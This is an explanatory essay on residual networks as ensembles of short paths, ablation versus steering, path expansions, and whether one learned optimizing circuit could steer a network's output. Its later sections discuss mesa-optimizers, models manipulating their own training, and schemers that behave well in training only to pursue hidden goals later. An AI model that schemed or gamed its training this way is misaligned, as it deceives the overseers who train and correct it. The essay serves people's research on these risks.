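# Residual networks as ensembles of short paths, and the influence of a single circuit

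## Residual networks, circuits and the question of influence

A residual network is a neural network in which each layer adds its output to a running sum instead of passing on the output alone. Researchers at Microsoft introduced the design for image recognition in 2015, and nearly all large language models now use it. Experimenters noticed early that, because of this additive structure, one can often delete a layer from a trained residual network with little change in what the network does. People who worry about AI systems that learn goals of their own have drawn on this fact to suggest that if no single part of the network matters much, a part that has learned to pursue something may not matter much either. Whether that follows depends on how the running sum works and on what it means for a part to matter.

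### The running sum

A layer takes a list of numbers, a vector, and turns it into another vector. Usually it multiplies the input by a table of learned weights and applies some simple nonlinear function. In an ordinary network each layer sees only the output of the layer before it. A residual connection is a link that carries a layer's input past the layer and adds it to the layer's output. Veit, Wilber and Belongie (2016), in *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks*, write the rule for the i-th block of such a network as

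yᵢ = yᵢ₋₁ + fᵢ(yᵢ₋₁)

where yᵢ₋₁ is the sum so far and fᵢ is whatever the block computes from it. If fᵢ returns zeros, the sum passes through untouched, so a block only ever supplies a correction.

Transformers, the networks behind current language models, apply this rule to text. To predict the next word after "The capital of France is", a transformer splits the text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives each position a starting vector, the embedding. Every layer then reads the vector at each position and adds another vector to it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this sum the residual stream and describes it as a communication channel, since the layers affect one another only through it and it does no processing itself. It has hundreds of numbers per position in small models and can have tens of thousands in large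 ones. The vector a component adds is called its write.

Attention layers alternate with feed-forward layers. An attention layer has several heads that work in parallel, each moving information between positions. To finish the sentence about France, some head has to pick up what the stream holds at "France" and write it at "is", where the model makes its prediction. A feed-forward layer works on each position separately. After the last layer, the model rescales the sum at the final position to a standard size (layer normalization) and multiplies it by another learned table, the unembedding. This gives every token in the vocabulary a score, called a logit, and a standard formula turns the logits into probabilities. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) shows that if the rescaling factor is held fixed, each logit is a plain sum with one contribution from each layer. One can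 therefore calculate how many points a given head added to the score for "Paris".

A circuit is a set of connected components that together carry out an identifiable computation. Elhage and colleagues found a small one in models with two attention layers and no feed-forward layers. At each position, a head in the first layer records which token came just before. A head in the second layer, called an "induction head", uses this record to find earlier occurrences of the current token and raises the logit of whatever followed them. If "Harry Potter" appeared earlier and the text has reached "Harry", the circuit promotes "Potter". It also works on repeated strings of random tokens, which the model can't have learned from ordinary text. The first head influences the second only through what it writes to the residual stream.

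### A worked example

An invented model with a stream of two numbers is enough to define the remaining terms. It has to complete "The capital of France is" with either "Paris" or "London". The model uses the first number in the stream as the logit for "Paris" and the second as the logit for "London". Most of the network, including the embedding, writes a total of (1, 3), which mildly favors "London". An early head, A, writes (4, 0). A later head, B, reads the stream and writes (3, 0) if the first number is below 3, and nothing otherwise.

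| Run | A's write | B's write | Added vector | Logits (Paris, London) | Probability of "Paris" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | (4, 0) | (0, 0) | none | 5, 3 | 88% |
| A ablated, B held fixed | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | none | 1, 3 | 12% |
| A ablated, B free to respond | (0, 0) | (3, 0) | none | 4, 3 | 73% |
| A's write copied from another prompt | (0, 4) | (3, 0) | none | 4, 7 | 5% |
| Steering | (4, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 4) | 5, 7 | 12% |

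Ablating a component means replacing its output with zeros, with its average over many inputs, or with its value on some other input, and then seeing what changes. Suppose we zero A and force B to keep writing what it wrote in the intact run. The Paris logit falls from 5 to 1. This drop of 4 is the direct effect of the ablation, meaning the change in a logit that comes from the component's own write when all later components are held fixed. If we instead recompute B's output, B reads only 1 from the first slot and writes (3, 0), which raises the Paris logit to 4. The total effect, with later components allowed to change, is a drop of 1, and the model still answers "Paris". The 3 points that B makes up are self-repair, which experimenters have also measured in real language models.

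In the fourth run, we change A's write instead of removing it. Suppose that A writes (0, 4) on the prompt "The capital of England is", and we copy this write into the run about France. B still adds its 3 points to Paris, but London now has 7 and wins easily. In the last run, we leave both heads alone and add a chosen vector to the stream between them, which is called steering. Any strength above 2 in the London direction flips the answer.

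The table leaves out layer normalization, a common form of which divides the final sum by its root-mean-square size. In the intact run that size is about 4.1, and the logits become 1.21 and 0.73. After steering it is about 6.1, and they become 0.82 and 1.15. The steering vector put nothing in the Paris slot, but the Paris logit still fell by a third, because a large write makes every other contribution smaller after rescaling. In a stream with thousands of dimensions, a write has to be very large before this effect is noticeable.

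### Optimizing circuits

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) introduced the standard vocabulary for the worry about learned goals. It defines an optimizer as a system that searches internally through a space of possibilities (outputs, plans, policies) for those that score high on an objective the system itself represents explicitly. The definition depends on the system's internal algorithm rather than its results. A bottle cap reliably keeps water in a bottle, but it isn't an optimizer because its designer did the searching. Training is an optimizer, since it searches through possible weights. When training produces a network that itself runs a search, the paper calls that network a mesa-optimizer and the objective it uses in its search a mesa-objective.

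They don't expect every trained network to be like this. For many of the models of 2019 they thought it more favorable for training to do nearly all of the optimization in advance and leave behind a network of highly tuned heuristics. Their argument for why search might appear anyway is a small piece of arithmetic. Let P be the optimization power that training has to spend, N the number of different situations that each need their own policy, x the amount of optimization that the trained network does for itself when it runs, and f(x) what it costs training to produce a network able to do that much. Each situation then receives

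(P − f(x)) / N + x

As N grows, training effort is spread more thinly while x is not divided, so search at run time becomes more advantageous. Hubinger and colleagues present this as a toy model with questionable simplifications, which seems right, but it suggests how a network that is mostly heuristics might come to contain some search.

They use "mesa-optimizer" for a whole network that implements a search, and warn explicitly that it does not mean a subsystem or a subagent. In informal discussion, though, people often picture the optimizer as one part of a larger network. EleutherAI's *Towards Deconfusing Gradient Hacking*, which concerns models that might manipulate their own training, treats "some kind of agent embedded inside a larger network" as the most intuitive way to frame its subject. The narrower term "optimizing circuit" is more useful for that picture. It means a circuit that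 compares candidate actions or outputs by some criterion and promotes the best one. The induction head probably doesn't qualify, because it doesn't weigh one continuation against another. It searches only in a loose sense, by looking up a matching token and copying what came next.

An example from Hubinger and colleagues shows why it would matter if such a circuit could set a network's behavior. An agent learns to reach doors in mazes where all the doors happen to be red. Training cannot distinguish the criterion "reach a door" from "reach something red", because both score perfectly. In a maze with blue doors and red objects that aren't doors, the agent may competently navigate to a red object instead of a door. The criterion might belong to one circuit among many heuristics. If that circuit can only slightly change the output, the heuristics compensate for most of the error. But if it can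 override them, the network does what the circuit's criterion favors in unfamiliar situations, and the heuristics offer little protection even though they make up most of the network.

### Two claims about one circuit

Those who expect a single circuit to have only a small influence on the output can point to the number of paths through a residual network. Data can enter each block or skip it, so Veit and colleagues redraw a network of n blocks as a collection of 2ⁿ paths, which they call the unraveled view. One of their image classifiers had 54 blocks and so about 18 quadrillion paths, nearly all of which skip many blocks. They also found that the paths do not depend strongly on one another, since deleting a single block usually made no noticeable difference. In this respect the network behaves like an ensemble, a set of separately trained networks whose predictions are averaged, although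 Veit and colleagues say that it is not strictly one. The dilution claim extends this to circuits. It holds that any one circuit lies on a limited share of the paths and the others add their own partly redundant contributions, so the circuit has little influence on the output. Veit and colleagues did not claim this. They were writing about image recognition and why very deep networks can be trained at all, and others extended the argument to learned optimizers.

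The rival claim, that a circuit does not need many paths to have influence, starts from the same sum. Elhage and colleagues observe that information a component adds to the stream persists unless another layer actively deletes it, and that every later layer reads from the stream. On this view, one write is enough if it is large and points in a direction that later layers or the unembedding respond to. In the worked example, head A changed the answer with a single vector no larger than the one it normally writes.

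Elhage and colleagues also report findings that count against a simple version of this. They saw hints that some neurons and heads manage memory by reading what an earlier component wrote and writing its negative. A head also works in a small subspace, often 64 or 128 dimensions, so two heads can write to separate parts of the stream and never interact. This protects a write from interference, but it also means that a write may have no effect on later components. Their detailed analysis covers attention-only models of at most two layers and sets layer normalization aside. It establishes that the architecture permits a persistent write that every later component can read, but how strong such writes are in a large model has to be measured.

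Counting paths cannot settle the disagreement, because a count doesn't measure how large the paths' contributions are or whether they have the same sign. Suppose a circuit's write moves the gap between two logits by 4, and a thousand other paths each move it by 0.01. If the signs of the small contributions are random, they add up to something like 0.3, and the write determines the output. If they all have the opposite sign to the write, they add up to 10 and outweigh it. Settling the disagreement therefore requires knowing how large a circuit's write is compared with the sum of the other contributions, how far those contributions share a direction, and whether later components amplify or cancel the write.

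### Necessity and sufficiency

Part of the disagreement arises because the two claims rely on different experiments. Deleting a block tests necessity, or whether removing the component changes the output. Steering, or copying a write from one run into another, tests sufficiency, or whether the component's write can change the output. Head A passes only the second test, since removing it leaves "Paris" in place but a different write from it produces "London".

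Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, use logic gates to explain why neither result implies the other. Suppose a component C becomes active when A or B does. Disabling A alone changes nothing because B still activates C, but when both are off, switching A back on restores the behavior. A is therefore sufficient but not necessary. If C needs both A and B, disabling A breaks the behavior, and restoring A alone does not bring it back. Heimersheim and Nanda suggest thinking of backup heads, which take over when another head is disabled, as OR gates. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) lists backup behavior among the things that automatic circuit-finding algorithms handle badly.

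The choice of replacement can blur the distinction between necessity and sufficiency. Zeroing A removes its write without replacing it. Replacing A's write with the one from the England prompt is also usually called ablation, but the output then changes because the new write carries its own answer. Reporting only that "ablating A flips the answer" would therefore present a test of sufficiency as a test of necessity.

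Sufficiency results are also easy to overread. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, point out that when adding a scaled vector shifts a model's behavior, the experiment shows that the vector can control the output, but not that the model uses it in its own computation, and the vector may mix several concepts or exploit a shortcut. The difference between these claims is large for optimizing circuits. A successful steering experiment shows that the stream can carry a write strong enough to decide the output, but not that any circuit produced by training would make a write of that size in that direction.

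The results of both tests also depend on the inputs the experimenter chooses. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that replacing activations does not support claims about a model's behavior outside the tested prompts. This limit matters more for an optimizing circuit than for most components, because such a circuit might write almost nothing on familiar prompts, where heuristics already give good answers, and write strongly only when the heuristics fail. Deleting it would then have almost no effect on familiar prompts, even if it strongly affected the output on others.

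## The mathematics of paths

The dilution claim rests on a count of paths. Veit and colleagues arrive at this count by substituting the rule for one block into the rule for the next. Take a network of three blocks with input y₀. The last block gives

y₃ = y₂ + f₃(y₂)

Writing y₂ as y₁ + f₂(y₁) turns this into

y₃ = [y₁ + f₂(y₁)] + f₃(y₁ + f₂(y₁))

and writing y₁ as y₀ + f₁(y₀) gives

y₃ = [y₀ + f₁(y₀) + f₂(y₀ + f₁(y₀))] + f₃(y₀ + f₁(y₀) + f₂(y₀ + f₁(y₀)))

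The substitutions are exact, so the last line is still what the network computes. It contains y₀ eight times, and each appearance marks one path, which passes through the functions wrapped around that y₀. The first y₀ has none, so its path skips every block. The last is inside f₁, which is inside f₂, which is inside f₃, so its path goes through all three. Each substitution doubles the number of appearances, because the stream both enters the block and bypasses it. A network with n blocks therefore has 2ⁿ paths, and one can label each path with a string of n binary digits, 1 for a block it passes through and 0 for a block it skips.

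The length of a path is the number of blocks it passes through. A path of length k passes through k of the n blocks, so there are C(n, k) = n!/(k!(n−k)!) paths of that length. For three blocks this gives one path of length 0, three of length 1, three of length 2 and one of length 3. Lengths follow the binomial distribution, like the number of heads in n tosses of a fair coin, and they cluster around n/2. In the 54-block image classifier the average length is 27, and more than 95% of the paths pass through 19 to 35 blocks. Only one path passes through all 54, and an ordinary 54-layer network has only that path. If we count routes through individual neurons instead of layers, an ordinary network has many paths too, but they all have the same length.

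### How the count dilutes a circuit

Half of all paths pass through any given block. A circuit's share of the paths becomes small under two further assumptions. The first is that only short paths matter. Veit and colleagues measured how much gradient, the signal that training uses to adjust weights, arrives along paths of each length, and in the 54-block network nearly all of it came along paths of 5 to 17 blocks. The second assumption is that a circuit needs several blocks working in sequence, which is plausible for an optimizing circuit because comparing candidates takes several steps.

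Suppose, then, that only paths of length 10 matter. The share of them that use a given block is k/n, or 10/54, which is 18.5%. For a circuit of m blocks, fix those m blocks and choose the remaining k − m from the n − m that are left. The share of paths that contain the whole circuit is

C(n−m, k−m) / C(n, k)

For five blocks this is about 0.008%, or one path in 12,500.

| Blocks in the circuit | Share of paths of length 10 | Share of paths of length 27 | Share of all paths |
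|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18.5% | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 3.1% | 24.5% | 25% |
| 3 | 0.48% | 11.8% | 12.5% |
| 5 | 0.008% | 2.6% | 3.1% |

If every path contributed equally to the output, a five-block circuit would control almost nothing, and longer circuits would control even less.

But the circuit's share depends heavily on what one counts. About 66% of the paths of length 10 pass through at least one of its five blocks. One can also write the final stream as the input plus one write per block, which gives 55 terms. The circuit's last block supplies one of them, or 1.8%. The share is therefore 0.008%, 1.8% or 66%, although the network behaves identically however one groups its terms.

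### Why a count is not an influence

The simplest network in which one can calculate each path's contribution has a stream of a single number. Let block i multiply what it reads by aᵢ and add the result to the stream. The output is then

yₙ = (1 + a₁)(1 + a₂) … (1 + aₙ) y₀

Multiplying out the brackets gives 2ⁿ products, one per path, and the weight of a path is the product of the multipliers along it. Exactly half of the paths go through block i, and if the multipliers are positive, those paths carry a share aᵢ/(1 + aᵢ) of the output. That share is 9% for a multiplier of 0.1 and 91% for a multiplier of 10. If five blocks each have a multiplier of 10, only 3.1% of the paths go through all five, but those paths carry 62% of the output.

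The sign of a block's multiplier matters as much as its size. A block with a multiplier of −1 writes the negative of whatever it reads, so the paths through it exactly cancel the paths that skip it, and the output is zero whatever the other blocks do. In a stream with many dimensions, the direction of a write plays the role of the sign. A write at right angles to the direction that separates "Paris" from "London" doesn't change the gap between their logits, however large the write is (ignoring layer normalization).

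The same weighting determines which path lengths matter. If all the multipliers equal β, the paths of length k have a total weight of C(n, k)βᵏ. For 54 blocks, this total is largest near length 5 when β is 0.1 and near length 36 when β is 2. Littwin and Wolf (2016) derive a version of this for networks with many units per layer in *The Loss Surface of Residual Networks*. Their β grows with the width of the layers, the scale of the weights and the fraction of units that are active. In a deep network, nearly all of the weight falls on paths of length close to β/(1 + β) times the depth.

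Littwin and Wolf also argue that β changes during training. With a common way of initializing the weights, it starts below 1, so paths shorter than half the depth dominate at first. Training then raises it, mainly through batch normalization, which rescales a layer's outputs using statistics of the current batch of examples and then multiplies them by a learned factor. In a small 10-layer network, these factors grew during training. The derivation treats each path as open or closed at random and assumes that a limited set of weights repeats evenly across the network. Littwin and Wolf grant that such assumptions do not hold in real networks, so I would not trust the derivation for exact path lengths. It does show that two networks with the same 2ⁿ paths can depend on very different ones.

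In *Jet Expansions of Residual Computation*, Chen, Xu and colleagues (2024) ablated four heads in the first attention layer of OLMo-7B, an open language model, and measured how much each ablation lowered the logit of a continuation that the head seemed to promote. The drop was 0.157 for a head associated with mathematical text, 0.0093 for one that helps compose dates, 0.0019 for one that completes phrases like "for use purposes", and 0.0001 for one that promotes phrases like "into account". These effects differ by a factor of more than a thousand, although the heads are in the same layer and lie on equally many paths. Chen and colleagues call the interventions preliminary and suspect that some drops are small because other components promote the same continuation.

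Short paths can still be important. *Attention is Not All You Need* (2021) tests paths in trained attention networks by scoring predictions made from a chosen set of paths without the rest. In each layer, a path goes through one head or skips the layer. Paths through one head reached an accuracy above 0.8 on a memorization task, above 0.6 on sorting and above 0.65 on finding the convex hull of a set of points. Longer paths did little better than random guessing. The paper concludes that the transformer relies almost exclusively on short paths. This is a reasonable reading for these small tasks, but a path that is useless alone can be useful in the sum, for example by correcting an error that the short paths share.

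### Paths that interact

In a real network, a path generally has no separate contribution of its own, because blocks are nonlinear. For a nonlinear f, f(a + b) need not equal f(a) + f(b). In the unrolled formula, the term f₂(y₀ + f₁(y₀)) contains two paths, one that enters block 2 directly and one that passes through block 1 first. Block 2 receives only the sum of y₀ and f₁(y₀), and there is no general way to split its output into a part for each path.

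A transformer layer with attention followed by a feed-forward part computes (MLP + Id) ∘ (Att + Id). Here Att is attention, MLP is the feed-forward part, Id passes the stream through unchanged, and ∘ means that the right-hand function acts first. This does not expand into MLP ∘ Att + MLP + Att + Id, a sum of four separate paths, because the MLP is nonlinear, so MLP ∘ (Att + Id) does not equal MLP ∘ Att + MLP. The unraveled view correctly shows the routes by which data reaches the output, but the output is not the sum of what each route would produce alone.

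Suppose the residual stream is a single number that starts at y₀ = 0.8 and passes through two blocks. Block 1 always writes 0.7. Block 2 writes nothing if it reads less than 1, and otherwise writes ten times the excess over 1. In the intact network, block 2 reads 1.5 and writes 5, so the output is 6.5. Computed separately, the path that skips both blocks gives 0.8 and the path through block 1 alone gives 0.7. The two paths through block 2 give nothing, because block 2 would read only 0.8 on one and only 0.7 on the other. The four paths add up to 1.5, and the remaining 5 can't be assigned to any single path. If we cut the route from block 1 into block 2 but let block 1 still write to the output, block 2 reads 0.8 and writes nothing. Cutting that path therefore also changes the contribution of the path that enters block 2 directly, even though that path is still in place.

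Interaction can also make a single block behave like the OR gate of Heimersheim and Nanda. If block 2 is replaced with one that copies what it reads but never writes more than 0.5, the new block writes 0.5 in the intact network and still writes 0.5 when either input is missing. So a network can keep working after a path is removed even if that path was not one of many small independent contributions.

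What remains exact in a nonlinear network, as Chen and colleagues note, is the running sum itself, whose number of terms grows only linearly with depth:

yₙ = y₀ + f₁(y₀) + f₂(y₁) + … + fₙ(yₙ₋₁)

Each write depends on everything before it. In *Learning Deep ResNet Blocks Sequentially using Boosting Theory*, Huang, Ash and colleagues (2017) build on a sum of this kind. Boosting combines many weak classifiers, each trained to fix the earlier ones' mistakes. They attach a linear classifier to the stream after every block and treat the change in scaled score from one classifier to the next as a weak classifier. These changes sum to the network's final score. They stress that this is "not a naive (weighted) ensemble", in which no member would depend on another's output.

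The exponential count is exact for gradients, though. By the chain rule, the derivative of yₙ with respect to y₀ is the product

(I + Jₙ) … (I + J₂)(I + J₁)

where I is the identity matrix and Jᵢ is the matrix of derivatives of block i at the stream it actually reads. Multiplying this out gives exactly 2ⁿ terms. A very small change to a component's write therefore does spread through the later blocks as a sum over paths. A large change need not, since it can push later blocks past a threshold or into a region where they stop responding. Path counting is thus on its firmest ground for tiny nudges and on its weakest for the strong writes at issue in the debate about optimizing circuits.

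### The linear case

The sum over paths is exact when every block is linear, since then f(a + b) does equal f(a) + f(b). Elhage and colleagues found a way to use this for transformers without feed-forward layers. An attention head does two things. It computes an attention pattern, a table of how much each position draws on each earlier one, and it uses this table to move information. The first step is nonlinear. The second is linear once the pattern is known. So they imagine running the model once to record all the patterns and then again with the patterns frozen. In the second run the logits are a linear function of the input tokens. For a model with one attention layer this function is

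T = Id ⊗ W_U W_E + Σₕ Aʰ ⊗ (W_U W_OVʰ W_E)

Here W_E is the embedding, W_U the unembedding, Aʰ the pattern of head h, and W_OVʰ the matrix that turns what the head reads into what it writes. The symbol ⊗ joins a matrix that mixes positions to a matrix that acts on the vector at each position. The first term is the path that skips the layer, and each head adds one more path. A second layer adds a term for every pair of heads, one from each layer:

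(Aʰ² Aʰ¹) ⊗ (W_U W_OVʰ² W_OVʰ¹ W_E)

Elhage and colleagues call a pair of composed heads a "virtual attention head", because it acts like one head with its own attention pattern and its own matrix. A two-layer model with 12 heads per layer has 24 single-head paths and 144 such pairs, and the number of longer chains grows quickly in deeper models.

Because the terms here are actually added together, their contributions can be measured. The first run saves the model's attention patterns. The second run fixes the patterns at their saved values and stores each head's output, but adds zeros to the stream in its place. Each later run adds the outputs stored in the previous run, which lets information pass through one more head. The differences in prediction error between runs give the contribution of paths of each length. In the two-layer model, the roughly 144 pairs of heads mattered little even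 in total, and the single-head terms of the second layer mattered most. Elhage and colleagues suspect that pairs matter more in larger models.

Because the procedure freezes attention patterns, this result is weaker evidence for the picture of many short, simple paths than it looks on its own. The same model contains the induction circuit, which needs two heads in sequence. The first head's output affects where the second head attends, so its influence enters through the frozen pattern Aʰ², and the whole circuit appears in the expansion of the logits as a path of length one. Ablating the first head in an ordinary run stops the second from finding the right place to copy from. Elhage and colleagues say explicitly that their result does not bear on this kind of cooperation. In larger circuits, too, a short path in the sum can stand for a computation with several steps. A search that worked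 by steering attention could also appear as a short path.

### An expansion for nonlinear networks

Dherin and Munn (2025), in *On residual network depth*, offer a formula that covers nonlinear blocks, and they present it as a proof of the ensemble view. They put a scale factor λ in front of each block, so that block i turns z into z + λFᵢ(z), and let z be the encoded input. Their Residual Expansion Theorem describes what n such blocks do in succession:

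R(z) = z + λ Σᵢ Fᵢ(z) + λ² Σᵢ<ⱼ F′ⱼ(z) Fᵢ(z) + O(λ³)

O(λ³) stands for everything of third order and above. Two blocks are enough to see where the terms come from. After block 1 the stream is z + λF₁(z). Block 2 adds λF₂(z + λF₁(z)). If λ is small, its input differs only slightly from z, and a Taylor expansion gives

F₂(z + λF₁(z)) = F₂(z) + λF′₂(z)F₁(z) + O(λ²)

Multiplying by λ and adding the stream gives the theorem for two blocks. Dherin and Munn extend it to n blocks by adding one block at a time. When the network's last step is linear, each term of R(z) contributes separately to the output.

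The zeroth-order term is the network with all blocks removed. The first-order sum is a collection of n small networks, each a single block that reads the original input. The second-order sum is harder to interpret. It has one term, F′ⱼ(z)Fᵢ(z), for each of the n(n−1)/2 pairs of blocks, where F′ⱼ(z) is the matrix of derivatives of block j at the network's input z. Each term is a linear estimate of how much block j's write would change if block i's write were added to its input, which is different from the output of a two-block network that feeds Fᵢ into Fⱼ. From the third order on, the terms involve higher derivatives, and Dherin and Munn describe them as significantly harder to interpret.

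The threshold example shows a limit of this expansion. At an input of 0.8, block 2 outputs zero and its derivative is zero, so the second-order term vanishes and the expansion predicts 0.8 + 0.7λ. This is exact while λ is below about 0.29, because block 1's scaled output is too small to push the stream over the threshold. At λ = 1, the expansion predicts 1.5, but the network outputs 6.5. Higher-order terms don't help, because all of block 2's derivatives at 0.8 are zero. An expansion around the input works worst for conditional circuits, which are inactive on most inputs but have a strong effect when another component switches them on.

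### How far it reaches when the factor is 1

In standard residual networks λ is 1, so its powers don't shrink. Dherin and Munn use their theorem to explain why such networks are hard to train without normalization. The number of terms at order k is at least C(n, k), so the output can explode as the network gets deeper. They trained image classifiers on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small images in ten classes. Without normalization and with λ = 1, a 10-layer network reached 85.2% accuracy, but networks of 100 and 1,000 layers failed to train. With λ = 1/√n, the three depths reached 88.0%, 89.0% and 86.8%, close to the 90.0%, 89.0% and 88.3% of networks with batch normalization and λ = 1. In another experiment, with 16 blocks and a single learning rate, training diverged at every λ they tried above 1/√n.

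These experiments support the explanation of instability, but they do not test how much of a trained network's output the first two orders reproduce, which a dilution argument would need to show. A rough calculation for 54 blocks suggests when truncation might be safe. If every term has size 1 before it is multiplied by its power of λ, the total at each order depends on whether the terms point the same way or in random directions.

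| Scale factor | Orders 1, 2 and 3, same direction | Orders 1, 2 and 3, random directions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 54; 1,431; 24,804 | 7.3; 38; 157 |
| 1/√54 | 7.3; 26.5; 62.5 | 1; 0.70; 0.40 |
| 1/54 | 1; 0.49; 0.16 | 0.14; 0.013; 0.001 |

Whether or not the terms share a direction, the orders shrink with a factor of 1/54 and grow with a factor of 1. With a factor of 1/√54, whether they shrink or grow depends on how far the terms share a direction, which cannot be determined by counting paths. Networks without normalization also did best with a factor of 1/√n at every depth tested. Dherin and Munn think that 1/n may suppress the higher orders too much, which would mean that the longer interactions are useful.

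Normalization, however, rescales what each block reads or writes, so the effective factor differs from the one written in the architecture. De and Smith (2020), in *Batch Normalization Biases Residual Blocks Towards the Identity Function in Deep Networks*, show that at initialization batch normalization shrinks a block's write relative to the stream by roughly the square root of the depth. For 54 blocks that is a factor of about 7, so an untrained network with a nominal factor of 1 sits near the middle row of the table. This result applies to the start of training, and if Littwin and Wolf are right the scales grow afterwards. Transformers normalize differently, and Dherin and Munn leave them to future work. A more basic reason for doubt is that the theorem evaluates every block at the encoded input, while a late block in a trained language model reads a stream to which dozens of layers have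 already added. Unless those additions are small on the scale that matters for that block, we can infer little about what it does from its derivative at the embedding.

Chen and colleagues do not rely on a small factor. Their jet expansions apply truncated Taylor series around points that the user chooses, such as what each block adds to the residual stream, and keep an explicit remainder for whatever the polynomial terms miss. One version yields 2ⁿ paths for a nonlinear network. The remainder need not vanish as the order rises, and they regard the expansions as ways to rewrite a network rather than approximate it. Still, they report that expanded logits can closely match the originals. For several GPT models, the average cosine similarity between the two over 100 example sentences was close to 1, the value for vectors that point the same way.

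That result supports path counting less than it may seem to. The expansions scored this way expand only the final step, from the last stream to the logits. They use the stream state or block writes that the network actually computed, so the score does not test the split into 2ⁿ paths. Cosine similarity can also be high between logit vectors that favor different outputs. For example, (10, 9) and (9, 10) have a similarity of 0.994.

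## The argument from short paths to weak optimizers

The path counts so far describe a single finished network. The AI researcher Quintin Pope used a different count, the number of weight settings that would solve a training task, to argue that networks are unlikely to contain long chains of hidden reasoning. He was replying to the philosopher Joe Carlsmith's 2023 report on scheming. A schemer is a model that behaves well in training only because it has some other goal and expects good behavior to serve that goal later.

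The case for expecting schemers also relies partly on counting. Many different goals would lead a model to behave well in training as a means to an end, and few would lead it to behave well for its own sake, so schemers might make up most of the networks that training could produce. Pope objects that we should count networks rather than goals. By the same reasoning, he says, an image generator should draw a llama in its early layers, erase it, and then draw what the user asked for, because there are so many possible llamas. But drawing and erasing a llama constrains many weights, and a network that skips the llama can leave those weights at almost any value, so llama-drawing networks are rare. Pope thinks schemers are rare for the same reason, since a schemer has to hold a goal and reason from it that good behavior is useful before it starts on the task.

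### Counting serial and parallel circuits

Pope then applies the idea to depth. Suppose a network can solve a problem either with one chain of n steps or with two separate chains of n/2 steps. Both solutions constrain the same number of weights. In the long chain, each step has to come after the one before it, while the two short chains can be placed at different layers independently of each other. The parallel solution can therefore fit into the network in more ways, and Pope concludes that training should favor short, parallel circuits. He adds that every sequential step adds another chance of failure. He also cites the 2016 paper by Veit and colleagues, in which short paths dominated, as consistent with a bias toward shallow computation.

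In a network of 12 layers, a serial circuit of six steps needs six different layers in a fixed order, so there are C(12, 6) = 924 ways to place it. A circuit of three steps has C(12, 3) = 220 placements. Two independent three-step circuits have 220 × 220 = 48,400 placements, about 52 times as many as the serial circuit.

The factor of 52 depends on how much of the network the circuit fills:

| Layers in the network | Placements of one six-step circuit | Placements of two three-step circuits | Ratio |
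|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1 | 400 | 400 |
| 12 | 924 | 48,400 | 52 |
| 24 | 134,596 | 4,096,576 | 30 |
| 96 | 927,048,304 | 20,414,694,400 | 22 |

For a six-step circuit, the ratio falls toward 20 as layers are added. The count therefore weighs mainly against circuits nearly as deep as the network, and much less against a six-step circuit in a large language model.

The argument also rests on assumptions that real networks may not meet. Each step has to fit in one layer, and steps from both short chains must be able to share a layer. The two chains must do different jobs, because if they are interchangeable, only 24,310 of the 48,400 placements are distinct. The weakest assumption is that every placement corresponds to an equally large region of weight space. If the parallel solution needed one more weight to stay within a fiftieth of its usual range, that would roughly cancel its advantage.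 A single attention head has thousands of weights, so small differences in how tightly the two solutions constrain them could easily matter more than the number of placements.

The counting argument also depends on the task having a parallel solution. Six independent one-step circuits have 12⁶ = 2,985,984 placements, over 3,000 times as many as the serial circuit, so the number of placements alone would favor networks that never compose anything. But trained networks do compose, as in the induction circuit, which needs two heads in sequence. Training builds it because no single head of the usual kind can do the same job.

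The 2016 result adds little to this. Short paths dominate whenever each block multiplies what passes through it by a small factor, whether or not shallow circuits have more weight settings.

### Whether training follows the count

Counting weight settings predicts what training will produce only if training finds solutions roughly in proportion to how many settings implement them. Evan Hubinger discussed this premise in his 2022 talk *How likely is deceptive alignment?*. He contrasted low path dependence, where similar training runs end in essentially the same simple solution, with high path dependence, where the result depends on the route a particular run takes.

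Hubinger cited evidence for both low and high path dependence. Mingard and colleagues found that the probability of gradient descent reaching a given solution was similar to the probability of getting it by drawing weights at random and keeping only the draws that perform well. This supports low path dependence, which the counting argument requires. But researchers who fine-tuned copies of the language model BERT on the same data sometimes got models that generalized very differently, which suggests high path dependence. Hubinger leaned slightly toward low path dependence but considered both plausible. If path dependence is high, the number of final weight settings matters less than whether each intermediate stage improves performance. A long serial circuit may do badly by that measure too, since its first five steps might bring no benefit until the sixth is in place.

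Pope had compared two models. One starts from a goal, reasons that it should do well in training, works out how, and does it. The other only does the last two steps. Hubinger's reply, which doesn't depend on depth, is that working out how to do well is the hard part, and every model needs some way of doing it. A model could store a detailed specification of what training rewards, or it could derive the specification from a long-term goal and its knowledge of the world, which might take fewer weights. Pope responds that the derivation needs weights too, because the network must contain circuits to carry it out. Hubinger accepts this but denies that a network can therefore save weights by memorizing the result of the derivation, just as networks don't save weights by memorizing all their training data.

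The two agree that computation at run time uses weights, but disagree about whether storing the answer uses more. Counting placements can't settle this disagreement. Carlsmith treated Pope's point as a version of what his report calls a speed argument, the argument that training penalizes schemers for their extra reasoning. He thought it might be the strongest single argument against scheming if combined with the claim that training reliably reaches the networks it favors. He found both parts plausible but was less confident in them than Pope was.

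### Tests of hidden depth

*The Depth Ceiling* (Xu, Jettkant and Ruis, 2026) bears on depth more directly than the count does. It gave models a graph in which several branches of equal length spread out from a central node, and the model had to name the first node on the branch leading to a given target. The branches look alike near the center, so the model had to trace the connection through the whole branch. It had to do this in one forward pass, a single run through the layers, and training rewarded only the final answer.

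A small eight-layer transformer learned to solve problems of up to three steps, and adding layers did not raise its limit. Fine-tuned versions of GPT-4o and Qwen3-32B reached five steps, and GPT-5.4, which Xu and colleagues could test only with examples in the prompt, reached seven. Models trained only on six-, seven- or eight-step problems never did better than guessing, but some models trained on five-step problems could then solve problems of up to eight steps. Xu and colleagues conclude that the main difficulty is discovering the strategy, because a partial strategy earns no reward.

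This supports the claim that training has trouble forming deep serial circuits, though for a different reason from Pope's. It also makes the claim depend on the training data. Xu and colleagues cite earlier work in which small transformers trained on a mixture of shallow and deep problems learned to plan at least 15 steps ahead. Ordinary training data also contain problems of many depths, so training on a mixture may be closer to how language models learn than training at a fixed depth.

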